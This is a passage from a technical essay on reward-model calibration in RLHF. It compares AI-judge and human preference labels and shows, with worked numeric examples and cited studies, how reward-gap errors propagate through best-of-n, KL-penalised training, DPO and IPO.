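If the judge always gives the same verdict on the same pair, a reward model that predicts every verdict correctly is calibrated when it assigns probabilities of 0 and 1. A less accurate reward model can also be calibrated, for example if the verdicts it predicts with 90% probability are correct nine times out of ten. *RewardUQ* distinguishes epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a model's lack of knowledge, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the data. A fixed rule has no randomness, so the remaining 10% is entirely epistemic. With human votes, some of it could come from disagreement between people, which more training data wouldn't remove.

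A fixed rule usually determines correctness too, since a right answer to an arithmetic question stays right. A probability calibrated to correctness gives the chance that the reward model has picked the right answer, but it doesn't measure how much worse the wrong answer is.

The difference can be large. Suppose people split 70 to 30 on every pair, the judge always sides with the majority, and a reward model gives the judge's choice a probability of 99%. Its expected log loss on the vote of a randomly drawn person is

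$$-0.7\log 0.99 - 0.3\log 0.01 \approx 0.01 + 1.38 = 1.39 \text{ nats},$$

where a nat is the unit of log loss when the logarithms are natural. The lowest possible loss is 0.61, for a model that predicts 70%. The table gives the results for several predictions, with every pair counted in both orders for the ECE.

| Probability given to the judge's choice | Log loss, judge | Log loss, people | ECE, judge | ECE, people |
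|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 70% | 0.36 | 0.61 | 30 points | 0 points |
| 90% | 0.11 | 0.76 | 10 points | 20 points |
| 99% | 0.01 | 1.39 | 1 point | 29 points |
| 99.9% | 0.001 | 2.07 | 0.1 points | 29.9 points |

Measured against people's votes, every prediction above about 86% has a higher loss than a prediction of 50%. Accuracy doesn't reveal this, because every model below the first row picks the answer that 70% of people prefer. A 99% prediction corresponds to a reward gap of $\log 99$, or 4.6, while the gap that matches people's votes is $\log(7/3)$, or 0.85.

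In this example, the judge always picks the more popular answer, and the reward model has learned to predict the judge almost perfectly. The error comes from reading the model's prediction of the judge as a prediction of what people would choose, not from the judge or the model.

### Telling the causes of overconfidence apart

A reward model can be overconfident about people's preferences because its labels came from a judge whose verdicts hide how divided people are, as in the example. It can also be overconfident because training on a limited number of pairs made the reward gaps too large, since the gaps keep growing after the model reproduces every label. Or the test pairs may differ from the training pairs, so that features that predicted the verdict in training no longer do.

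Developers can measure each effect by changing one thing at a time. In the table below, confidence is the average probability that the reward model assigns to the response it scores higher. The figures are invented.

| Pairs | Source of truth | Confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training pairs | Judge | 97% | 97% | 0 points |
| New pairs of the same kind | Judge | 97% | 91% | 6 points |
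| Pairs from the intended use | Judge | 97% | 84% | 13 points |
| The same pairs as in the row above | People | 97% | 68% | 29 points |

Moving to new pairs of the same kind adds 6 points, which is the overshoot from fitting limited data. Moving to pairs from the intended use adds another 7, which is the effect of the shift. Replacing the judge with people adds the last 16. More training pairs labelled by the same judge could reduce the first amount, and pairs closer to the intended use could reduce the second, but neither would reduce the third.

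The first three rows require only more verdicts from the same judge, with the same prompt and settings, which are easy to collect. The last row requires human votes. One per pair is enough to measure the average, but several per pair would show whether the 16 points come from people disagreeing with each other or from the judge often siding with the minority.

### Preference models trained on human labels

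In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic trained seven reward models, which it called preference models, with 13 million to 52 billion parameters. The training labels and the test votes came from the same pool of people, so the source of the judgements did not change between training and testing. Crowdworkers had chosen the more helpful of two responses at each turn of a conversation, or the more harmful one when they were trying to provoke bad behaviour.

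The researchers grouped held-out pairs by reward gap $\Delta$ and compared the models' accuracy in each group with $\sigma(\Delta)$. Models trained only on the helpfulness data were very well calibrated, and those trained on both kinds of data were slightly underconfident. The other two causes of overconfidence were also small, because the researchers typically made only one pass over the data and tested on pairs from the same source.

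They trusted the scores to predict only the choices of people who resemble their crowdworkers, and only within the range of scores tested. In a sample of about 320 pairs, the largest model agreed with Anthropic's researchers slightly more often than those researchers agreed with the crowdworkers, so human judgments don't provide a single standard either.

The preference models also did well on a separate set of comparisons that tests helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, with 86% accuracy against a human mean of 75%. But the 52-billion-parameter model was confidently wrong on three of these comparisons. In each, it preferred a polished but misleading answer to one that admitted ignorance. One of the misleading answers, written by Anthropic's researchers, explained American presidential elections with subtle errors. The researchers suggest that the model failed because it had been trained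 only on responses written by language models. If so, it failed because the test pairs differed from the training pairs.

### Benchmarks with a designated answer

Most of the recent calibration figures come from benchmarks that mark one response as the right choice. *RewardUQ* comes closest to testing reward models fitted to AI labels. It trained models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on about 62,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a data set labelled by AI. For each method, it chose among training settings that kept the ECE below 5 points on about 1,000 held-out UltraFeedback pairs. On RewardBench, a benchmark of pairs with hand-checked answers, the ECE typically stayed below 10 points.

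A reward model trained on AI labels can have modest calibration errors against both the labels and a benchmark. But the selection step removed badly calibrated settings, so the figures don't show how often ordinary training produces poor calibration. RewardBench also differs from UltraFeedback in both its pairs and its source of truth, so any increase in error could come from either. The smaller models gave probabilities close to 50% on most pairs and were slightly overconfident when their probabilities were further from 50%. *RewardUQ* describes the larger models as more overconfident.

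Other models have done much worse on RewardBench. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports an ECE of 26.7 points and an accuracy of 70% for a baseline built on Qwen-2.5-32B. Two versions of the paper's method, which predicts a distribution over ratings, had ECEs of 10.6 and 5.2 points and accuracies of 81% and 91%. The paper groups ratings into "bad", "normal" and "good" before computing the ECE, so its ECEs aren't directly comparable with the pairwise ones from *RewardUQ*.

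Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) conducted the broadest survey of existing reward models in *Calibrated Preference Learning*. They evaluated the Bradley–Terry models on the leaderboard of *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark with 1,865 prompts. Each prompt they used has four responses, one of which is designated as correct. They converted each model's four scores into the probability that each response is the best, grouped these probabilities into ten bins, and compared them with how often the responses were correct.

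Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate, but the two rankings didn't match exactly. The link was strongest in the categories that test safety and whether responses stay on topic, and weakest in mathematics and following precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that quality in the first two categories changes gradually, while one small slip can ruin a mathematical answer, so confidence is a poorer guide to correctness there.

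Two features of the study limit what it implies about preference strength. First, it measures calibration against the benchmark's correct answers, so a well-calibrated model is one whose confidence matches how often it is right on these prompts. Even these answers depend partly on a labelling rule, since *RewardBench 2* settles the answers to its mathematics prompts by majority voting. Second, Thies and colleagues prove that calibration for the top choice and calibration for smaller comparisons, such as pairs, are separate properties in general, so a model that is calibrated on the best of four may still give wrong pairwise probabilities.

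The other limit is that the researchers may have miscalculated the probabilities. Under Luce's choice formula, the probability that a response is best is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of the four exponentials. The paper's appendix instead divides the raw score by the sum of the raw scores. If four responses score 2, 1, 0 and −1, Luce's formula gives the best response 64%, and adding 10 to every score changes nothing. The appendix's formula gives it 100% before the addition and 29% after, even though the added constant is arbitrary. This may only be a slip in the appendix, since the main text refers to the correct model. If the researchers did use the printed formula, the reported errors would partly reflect each model's arbitrary constant.

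### Human votes

Researchers need people's votes on the test pairs to tell whether a reward model is overconfident about those votes. *InfAlign* (2024) cites earlier findings that two human raters often agree on less than 77% of comparisons in three common tasks. If two random people agree 77% of the time, a model that always picks the majority's choice would match between 77% and 87% of individual votes, depending on how the disagreement is spread over the pairs. A reward model with an average confidence above 87% would be overconfident about people's votes, however well it had learned their preferences.

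The largest test set discussed here comes from *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024). The benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, has 16,038 votes from 6,120 Chatbot Arena users and a separate set of prompts with answers that a program can check. The table compares accuracy on the votes for hard prompts with average accuracy on pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. The figures are from the benchmark's announcement, *Preference Proxy Evaluations*.

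| Scorer | Human votes, hard prompts | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 69% |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0% | 63% |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 64% |
| Baseline that favours longer answers | 59.8% | 46% |

A model that always gave the longer answer a 60% chance would be almost perfectly calibrated to these votes. It would be overconfident about correctness, because the longer answer is right only 46% of the time. Part of this difference may arise because the two responses in each pair come from different language models in the first set and from the same language model in the second.

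Athene-RM-70B was the most accurate reward model on the hard prompts, and the best combination of AI judges reached 68.6%. These systems date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. A system's expected calibration error (ECE) can't be smaller than the difference between its average confidence and its accuracy. If Athene-RM-70B had an average confidence of 95%, its ECE against these votes would be at least 28 percentage points.

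The benchmark doesn't report that average confidence. It reports Brier scores, which normally measure the squared error of probabilities, and Athene-RM-70B has a good one of 0.07. But Frick and colleagues compute this score against a ranking of the 20 language models that wrote the responses, not against individual votes. A pairwise Brier score of 0.07 would be impossible at 66.6% accuracy, because each wrong pick has a squared error of at least 0.25, which would put the average above 0.08. A reward model can predict which language model people like best overall and still be far too confident about individual answers.

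*CHARM* (2025) also works at this level, comparing win rates under a reward model with win rates implied by Chatbot Arena ratings. The comparison can expose a reward model that overvalues one language model's style, but opposite errors on individual pairs can cancel in a win rate.

Accuracy is a poor indicator of changes in reward scale. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) trained reward models on a public set of human preferences after swapping the winner and loser in a random share of pairs. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The average reward gap halved at about 16% swapped for a DeBERTa model and about 33% for Gemma-2-2B. The DeBERTa model's accuracy stayed above 61% with up to 30% swapped. Replacing human labels with those of a fixed judge removes disagreement, so we should expect the gaps to grow, with little change in accuracy.

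A direct test of that prediction would be to train the same reward model twice on the same pairs, once with human labels and once with AI labels, and compare how well each version is calibrated to people's votes. No published study appears to have done this. Lee and colleagues compared training on human feedback with training on AI feedback, but they measured only agreement between AI and human labels, how often people preferred one policy to another, and how often responses were harmless. To calculate agreement, they rounded the judge's probabilities to 0 or 1, so 60% and 99% counted as the same label.

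*Curriculum-RLAIF* (2025) trained a reward model based on LLaMA-3-8B with AI labels, then measured its accuracy on 500 pairs at each of four levels of human annotators' stated confidence. It also plotted a pretrained reward model's gaps against those levels. These results can show whether pairs people were unsure about are harder for the model, but accuracy at each level doesn't show whether the model's probabilities match the share of people who prefer each answer.

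### Answers that sound confident

The phrase "reward calibration" is also used in work on a different problem, whether reward models favour responses that state high confidence. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* by adding a confidence score from 0 to 10 to responses from RewardBench. They compared two copies of the same response, one with a score of 7 to 10 and the other with a score of 0 to 3. For good responses, the reward model ArmoRM preferred the high-confidence copy 2,884 times and the low-confidence copy 89 times. For bad responses, the counts were 2,598 and 374.

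ArmoRM preferred the good response in 92% of the original pairs, but in only 41% once the good response had a low confidence score and the bad one a high score. Leng and colleagues argue that this bias toward high confidence scores helps explain why chatbots overstate their confidence after reinforcement learning, and they change the training to counter it.

The calibration they want to improve is the match between the confidence a chatbot states and how often its answers are correct. This is separate from whether a reward model's pairwise probabilities match how often people prefer each answer. If 80% of people preferred the answer that sounded more confident, a reward model that gave that answer an 80% chance of being preferred would be calibrated to people's preferences but would still teach a chatbot to sound too sure. Another reward model could ignore stated confidence and still be miscalibrated,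 by giving a 99% chance to answers that only 70% of people prefer.

### A calibrated judge can still shift the reward

When we read a deterministic judge's verdicts as probabilities of 0 and 1, the judge is calibrated to people only if everyone agrees with every verdict. Getting probabilities from the judge instead and adjusting them to match human votes on average isn't enough to recover the right reward, as Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*.

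Suppose half the pairs differ only in accuracy and half only in brevity, and answer A is always one unit better on the feature that differs. The judge gives A 70% in every pair. People prefer A 80% of the time when it is more accurate and 60% of the time when it is briefer. Across all the pairs where the judge gives 70%, people choose A exactly 70% of the time, so the judge is calibrated. A Bradley–Terry fit with one weight for each feature nevertheless gets both weights wrong:

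| A is better on | Judge | People | Weight fitted to the judge | Weight fitted to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 80% | 0.85 | 1.39 |
| Brevity | 70% | 60% | 0.85 | 0.41 |

People value a unit of accuracy 3.4 times as much as a unit of brevity, but the fitted reward gives them equal weight. The judge's errors cancel in the average over all pairs, but not within each feature.

Du and colleagues give the general formula for a reward that is linear in known features. Let $X$ be the difference between the two responses' features, $q$ the judge's probability and $p^\star$ the probability that a person prefers the first response. If people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with weights $\theta^\star$, a fit to the judge's labels with unlimited data gives weights $\theta$ such that

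$$\theta - \theta^\star = H^{-1} b, \qquad b = \mathbb{E}\big[(q - p^\star)\,X\big].$$

The matrix $H$ measures how quickly the predicted probabilities change with the weights. The fit is right only if $b$ is zero, meaning the judge's errors are uncorrelated with every feature in this sense. Calibration requires only that the errors average to zero among pairs with the same $q$. In the example, $b$ is −0.05 for accuracy and 0.05 for brevity.

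The choice of pairs can also create a shift where there was none. A judge might undervalue accuracy in answers about programming and overvalue it in answers about history, so the errors cancel in a balanced data set. If developers then pick the pairs that look most informative, and most of these are about programming, the fitted weight on accuracy will be too low. Checking the judge against human votes on the balanced data would not reveal this.

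Du and colleagues proposed a way of choosing pairs that takes the judge's deviations into account, and tested it on 49,635 Chatbot Arena comparisons with 17 AI judges. They measured regret, the loss from using a policy based on the fitted reward instead of one based on a reference reward fitted to separate human votes. Their method lowered average regret by 29% compared with an otherwise identical method that ignored the deviations when choosing pairs. Accuracy on held-out human votes rose only from 58.21% to 58.27%.

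## What the trained policy inherits

A reward model that gets the gaps between scores wrong does harm only where the policy depends on the size of those gaps. Some methods use only which response scores higher, so a noiseless labeller's verdicts contain all the preference information these methods need. Others convert the size of a gap directly into a probability.

### Picking the best of several responses

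Best-of-n sampling is the simplest way to use a reward model. It draws $n$ responses to a prompt from the starting policy, scores them, and returns the one with the highest score. Replacing every score $r$ with $f(r)$, where $f$ is any strictly increasing function, doesn't change which response is returned.

We can describe the outcome using only how responses rank. For a given prompt, let $u$ be the share of the policy's output that a particular response beats. The best of $n$ draws ranks below that response with probability $u^n$, so on average it beats $n/(n+1)$ of the policy's output. With four draws, that average is the 80th percentile, whether the top responses are much better than the rest or only slightly better.

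Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model that ranks every pair correctly is optimal for best-of-n, for any policy and any $n$. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) derives a regularised version of best-of-n whose optimal policy keeps the top-scoring fraction $1/M$ of the starting policy's responses, so this version also needs only the reward model's ranking of responses.

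Sampling decisions need a correct ranking of the answers to each prompt, and some need more. If a developer has 1,000 draws to split between a medical question and a limerick, the best split depends on how much better the best answers to each prompt are than the others. A rule such as "send the answer to a person if its score is below 2" also needs more than a ranking.

### Training with a KL penalty

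Developers who train the policy itself usually maximise the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy $\pi_0$:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0\big).$$

The coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of moving. The best policy for this objective has a simple form, which Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, derive in a few lines. Define

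$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting this into the objective gives $J(\pi)/\beta = \log Z(x) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, which is largest when $\pi = \pi^*$. For two responses with reward gap $\Delta$, it follows that

$$\frac{\pi^*(A\mid x)}{\pi^*(B\mid x)} = \frac{\pi_0(A\mid x)}{\pi_0(B\mid x)}\; e^{\Delta/\beta}.$$

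Training multiplies the starting odds by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$, so an error in the gap changes the odds exponentially. In the earlier example with three answers, reducing the weight decay from 0.1 to 0.001 widened the gap between A and B from 1.76 to 5.25 with the same labels. With $\beta = 1$, the first gap multiplies the odds by about 6 and the second by about 190. Suppose the starting policy writes A once for every 20 times it writes B. Considering only these two answers, the trained policy picks A 23% of the time with the first reward model and 91% of the time with the second.

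This error is easy to correct. The gaps and $\beta$ affect the policy only through the ratio $\Delta/\beta$, so if every gap is three times too large, tripling $\beta$ restores the policy that the correct gaps would give. A developer who tries several values of $\beta$ and keeps the one with the best results makes this correction without noticing. Setting a KL limit $K$ instead of $\beta$ also removes the error, because doubling every score doesn't change which policy within $K$ of the starting policy has the highest reward.

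Retuning doesn't correct distorted spacing. One of the two labellers from earlier has utilities of 10, 9.9 and 0 for A, B and C, and the other has utilities of 10, 0.1 and 0. The penalised fit places B halfway between A and C for both. The table shows the best policy with $\beta = 2$ when the starting policy writes each answer a third of the time.

| Reward for A, B, C | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
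| 10, 9.9, 0 | 51% | 49% | 0.3% |
| 10, 0.1, 0 | 98.6% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 10, 5, 0 (equal spacing) | 92% | 8% | 0.6% |

For the first labeller, training on the equally spaced reward makes the policy nearly stop giving an answer that is almost as good as the best one. The policy moves twice as far from its start (0.79 nats instead of 0.39) and gains about 0.01 in average utility. Changing $\beta$ does not fix this, because equal spacing always makes the odds of A against B the same as the odds of B against C.

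Reward scales that differ between prompts cause a similar problem, because the same $\beta$ applies to every prompt. Suppose a right answer to a sum is worth 4 more than a wrong one, and the better of two poems is worth 0.5 more than the other. The reward model, fitted to noiseless labels, gives the two answers a gap of 1 and the two poems a gap of 3, perhaps because its hidden states for the poems are further apart. Suppose also that the starting policy is equally likely to choose either response in each pair.

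| Reward | $\beta$ | Right sum | Better poem |
|---|---|---|---|
| True utilities | 1 | 98% | 62% |
| Fitted | 1 | 73% | 95% |
| Fitted | 0.25 | 98% | 99.999% |
| Fitted | 6 | 54% | 62% |

Lowering $\beta$ until the policy gets sums right makes it write the same poem almost every time, while raising $\beta$ until the poems vary enough leaves the sums right only about half the time. Some training methods, such as group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), divide the rewards for each prompt by their standard deviation. This removes both accidental and real differences of scale between prompts, so a choice between two decent poems can count for as much as a choice between a safe dose and a dangerous one.

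### DPO when one response always wins

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the separate reward model, treats

$$\Delta = \beta \log \frac{\pi(A\mid x)\,\pi_0(B\mid x)}{\pi(B\mid x)\,\pi_0(A\mid x)}$$

as the reward gap and minimises the usual Bradley–Terry loss. If A wins a fraction $q$ of its comparisons with B, the loss is lowest at $\Delta = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$, and the fitted policy multiplies the starting odds of A against B by

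$$\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

| A's win rate | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 58 | 1.5 | 1.04 |
| 90% | 3.5 billion | 9 | 1.25 |
| 99.9% | about $10^{30}$ | 999 | 2.0 |
| 100% | infinite | infinite | infinite |

A large enough $\beta$ keeps the policy close to its starting point unless the win rate is 100%. At 100%, the best-fitting reward gap is infinite and stays infinite when divided by any $\beta$, so the loser's probability is zero. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty grows weaker as preferences become more deterministic. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes the same case in its description of the optimum, as log-odds of plus or minus infinity.

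People's labels can produce this result as well. If 80% of people prefer A and the data set contains three votes on the pair, all three favour A about half the time, and a single vote is always unanimous. The difference is that more votes would eventually correct the estimate for people, whereas a fixed judge's verdicts stay at 100% however many the developers collect. (As with reward models, conflicting labels on similar pairs can keep the optimum finite.)

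The same argument would apply to training with a separate reward model if that model reached its own optimum. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that standard RLHF holds up better in practice because the reward model underfits, which they regard as crucial to keeping the policy near its starting point. Regularisation keeps the reward gaps finite, so $\beta$ can still limit how far the policy moves. With a noiseless labeller, then, that distance depends on the reward model's weight decay and stopping time as much as on $\beta$. Developers can also stop DPO early, in which case the distance depends on when they stop.

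"A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences" describes a small experiment in which DPO had three possible actions and one comparison for each pair, with A beating B and C, and B beating C. After 18,000 training steps, the policy always chose A, for every $\beta$ tested. The paper also reports that DPO pushes the probability of an action that never wins to zero, regardless of $\beta$. It suggests this is likely to be common in real data, since a response that appears once has an even chance of never winning.

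### IPO's finite target

Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), maximises the policy's average win rate against sampled opponents, minus the KL penalty. A win rate can't exceed 1, so certainty no longer produces an infinite reward. For a single comparison, the loss is

$$\left(\log \frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}{\pi(y_l\mid x)\,\pi_0(y_w\mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2,$$

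so training aims to multiply the winner's odds by $e^{1/(2\beta)}$ and stops there. Overshooting the target raises the loss, which never happens with DPO when the labels are unanimous.

With two actions, an even starting policy and a labeller who always picks A, the best policies are:

| $\beta$ | DPO chooses A | IPO chooses A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 99.3% |
| 1 | 100% | 62% |
| 10 | 100% | 51% |

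In the three-action experiment, IPO likewise stayed close to its starting policy when $\beta$ was large. Those tests used only a few abstract actions, and Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues left language models to later work.

IPO restores developers' control over how far the policy moves, but it doesn't recover preference strength. The target margin is $1/(2\beta)$ for every comparison, so it is the same for "Canberra" against the wordy answer as for "Canberra" against "Sydney". When a noiseless labeller ranks several responses to a prompt and every pair appears equally often, the win rates are evenly spaced, and the IPO policy depends only on each response's place in the ranking.

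Jiang, Huang and Wei (2024), in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*, object that IPO doesn't properly control the distance either. The loss contains only the ratio of the two responses' probabilities, so multiplying both by the same number leaves it unchanged. Suppose the starting policy gives A, B and C a third each, the data compare only A with B, and $\beta = 1$. The target ratio of A to B is then 1.65. A policy with probabilities of 41.5%, 25.2% and 33.3% meets this target, but so does one with 1.65%, 1% and 97.35%, which leaves only 2.65% for the two responses that were compared. DPO has the same weakness. Wills and colleagues note that both responses in a pair can lose probability even when their ratio moves in the preferred direction.

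Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give a similar example in their appendix. Their proof that IPO has a single best policy assumes that the comparisons cover every response the policy can produce. That assumption is reasonable for three actions but not for text, where a prompt may have only two labelled responses among a vast number of possible ones. Jiang and colleagues add a term that rewards the policy for keeping a high probability on the starting model's training examples. An explicit KL penalty in RLHF applies to whatever the policy generates, including responses that nobody compared.

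### The right order but slow learning

The formula for $\pi^*$ describes where training would end, but developers usually stop long before that. Razin and colleagues studied how quickly the policy improves, and found that this depends on the reward's variance over the responses the policy is likely to write:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)^2\Big].$$

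The variance of the reward across a policy's responses to a prompt is half the average squared reward gap between two independently sampled responses. If the variance is small, the training signal is weak. "What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher? An Optimization Perspective" proves that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power $-1/3$. Halving every gap divides the variance by four, which raises this lower limit on training time by a factor of about 1.6.

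If all the gaps between rewards are too small, a larger learning rate or rescaled rewards can compensate, but uneven gaps are harder to correct. A reward model could rank every response perfectly and still give nearly the same score to everything the policy normally writes, with wide gaps only between responses that almost never occur. Razin and colleagues show that learning can then be arbitrarily slow, and slower than with a reward model that ranks most pairs wrongly but gives one good response a much higher score.

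They tested this with Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, using the reward model ArmoRM as the gold standard. They fitted five reward models to comparisons labelled by ArmoRM, varying how many of the responses came from the policy. For comparison, they trained the policy directly on the gold reward and on a compressed version that kept the order of the scores but shrank the gaps between them. They first put all the rewards on a common scale so that the variance would reflect the spacing of the scores.

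| Reward used to train the policy | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses |
|---|---|---|
| Five fitted reward models | 0.31 to 0.63 | 59% to 66% |
| Gold reward | 0.26 | 100% |
| Gold reward, compressed | 0.11 | 100% |

The compressed gold reward, built to have perfect accuracy and low variance, raised the gold reward significantly more slowly than the less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes over the data, a fitted reward model even worked better than the gold reward itself. With longer training, the policies trained on fitted models levelled off sooner, and their gold reward could start to fall. After one pass, improvement in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. These correlations are based on only six reward models, the five fitted ones and the compressed gold reward.

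The two versions of the gold reward would produce identical noiseless labels on every pair, but they train the policy at different speeds. So even when the order is perfect, the labels don't determine the training speed, which affects the result of a run of fixed length.

### Trade-offs between prompts

If a policy could choose the best response to each prompt independently, knowing the order of the responses would be enough to find the best policy. Real policies can't, because one network answers every prompt and the KL penalty limits how much it can change. Two papers from 2025 show that even unlimited noiseless comparisons can't determine how to make the resulting trade-offs.

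Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, treat a pretrained model as a fixed set of strategies for answering. Further training only changes which strategy the model applies to which prompt. The labeller can compare any two strategies' responses to any prompt without error. Crucially, they assume there are far more prompts than the model can tell apart, so it has to treat some different prompts alike.

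A variation on their example shows the difficulty. Strategies A and B are quick, but each is right on only some prompts. Strategy C is slow and always right. A quick answer is worth 1 if right and 0 if wrong. A slow answer is worth 0.9 to a patient user and 0.1 to an impatient one. The model can't distinguish the three prompts, so it must use the same strategy for all of them.

| Prompt | A | B | C, patient user | C, impatient user |
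|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Total | 2 | 1 | 2.7 | 0.3 |

Both users rank the answers A, C, B on the first two prompts and B, C, A on the third, so their labels are the same. But C is the best strategy for the patient user and the worst for the impatient one. Any algorithm that uses only the labels must treat both users the same way, so it fails at least one of them. The standard Bradley–Terry fit follows the Borda count, which ranks A first with four wins, followed by C with three and B with two.

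Zhao and colleagues prove that this can happen to any pretrained model and any training algorithm that uses only comparisons. For each such pair, there is a utility function for which the best achievable policy is better than the trained one by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. With 100 strategies, the factor is about 10, up to a constant. The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show how large the loss is for the utilities people actually have.

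They argue that careful reasoning is often like strategy C. A model that keeps checking its work avoids some serious mistakes, but on most prompts the checking only makes the answer longer. For each of 50 questions, they paired two correct answers, one that reconsidered earlier steps and one that didn't. An AI judge, Gemini 2.0 Pro, preferred the more direct answer in a large majority of cases. The test doesn't measure how much a policy trained on those verdicts would lose.

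Noise helps only if it has the right form, and the favourable results for noisy labels assume that the log-odds of a preference equal the utility difference in a unit that all prompts share. Zhao and colleagues also consider a labeller who prefers A to B with probability $u_A/(u_A+u_B)$. Multiplying every utility on one prompt by ten leaves these win rates unchanged, so they show how answers to the same prompt compare but not which prompt matters more. The guarantee fails again with this labeller, this time by a factor that grows like the number of strategies itself.

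Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, reach a similar conclusion without a theory of how language models work. They assume that training could produce only a limited set of models, and that one developer has consistent preferences over whole models, so disagreement between people plays no part. They prove that no algorithm using only ordinal comparisons picks the developer's favourite model for every such set and preference.

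In one example, a candidate model fixes a dangerous medical error, worth 100, and another improves the style of two other answers, worth 0.2 each. The second model wins on two prompts out of three, although the first is far better overall. If the medical fix were worth only 0.1, the labels would be the same, but the second model would be the right choice.

To show that training makes such trade-offs, Whitfill and Slocum tracked the loss on 100 validation examples through a DPO run. The average loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than at the start. This is weak evidence of a trade-off. The DPO gap is zero for every pair before training, so a higher loss means only that the policy moved towards the rejected response. A model that predicts 73% of unfamiliar labels correctly would produce the same figure, even if improving on one prompt never made it worse on another.

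### Over-optimisation and the MIT scaling study

If developers push a policy too far towards an imperfect reward, its answers get worse even as the score keeps rising, which is called over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward first rises roughly with the square root of the KL distance from the starting policy, then falls. With $\beta$ fixed, overly wide reward gaps move the policy further from its starting point, so they can take it past the peak.

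*AlpacaFarm* (2023), an early simulator of human feedback, added random errors to a language model's preferences to imitate the noise in human annotation. It reported that AI feedback could reproduce important features of training on human labels, including over-optimisation. These random errors keep the best-fitting reward gaps finite, which limits how far the policy moves, but they add no information about preference strength.

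The most detailed comparison of noiseless and noisy labels comes from Aouad and colleagues at MIT, and its results are much more encouraging than the impossibility theorems. They ask how much a policy can gain from $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$. In their theoretical model, the gold rewards of different responses are independent draws from one normal distribution with standard deviation $d$, and each response is a suitable answer to a given prompt with probability $p$. They prove that the average gain in gold reward satisfies

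$$\text{gain} \le d\,\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

for noiseless and Bradley–Terry labels alike. A small budget limits the gain through $K$, and a small data set limits it through $M$.

The bound is the same for both kinds of label because it doesn't depend on their content. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses and give the policy no information about the rest, so it can't do better than the best suitable response among those $2M$. This would hold even if every comparison revealed both exact rewards. For large data sets and budgets, a policy that uses only the order comes within a factor of about $\sqrt2$ of the bound, so knowing preference strength could add little in this model.

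This doesn't contradict the impossibility results, because the MIT model leaves out the trade-offs that lead to those results. Every reward comes from the same distribution, so no prompt has higher stakes than another, and choosing a good response to one prompt doesn't force a worse choice for another.

In the experiments, the gold model labelled between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, with 300 pairs of responses for each prompt. Aouad and colleagues trained smaller reward models on these labels and measured the gold reward on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. They fitted the curve $a + b\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, to the results for ten data-set sizes. For the smallest reward model, which had 0.6 billion parameters, with best-of-n selection, the fit had an $R^2$ of 0.992 with noiseless labels. With noisy labels it was 0.951, although the noise changed 33.6%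 of them. A curve in $\log M$ fitted about as well, with $R^2$ values of 0.990 and 0.954. The growth is slow, since $\sqrt{\log M}$ rises by only 40% between 600 and 300,000 comparisons.

We can learn little about reward gaps from these results, partly because best-of-n doesn't use them. The researchers also tested a method that does, reweighting the stored responses by $e^{r/\beta}$ as in the formula for $\pi^*$. The fits were almost the same, at 0.991 and 0.947. But for both methods, they tried a range of optimisation strengths ($n$ or $\beta$) for each reward model and reported the highest average gold reward on the evaluation prompts. If noiseless labels had made every score ten times too large, a $\beta$ ten times as large would have produced the same peak, so the results would not have shown the error.

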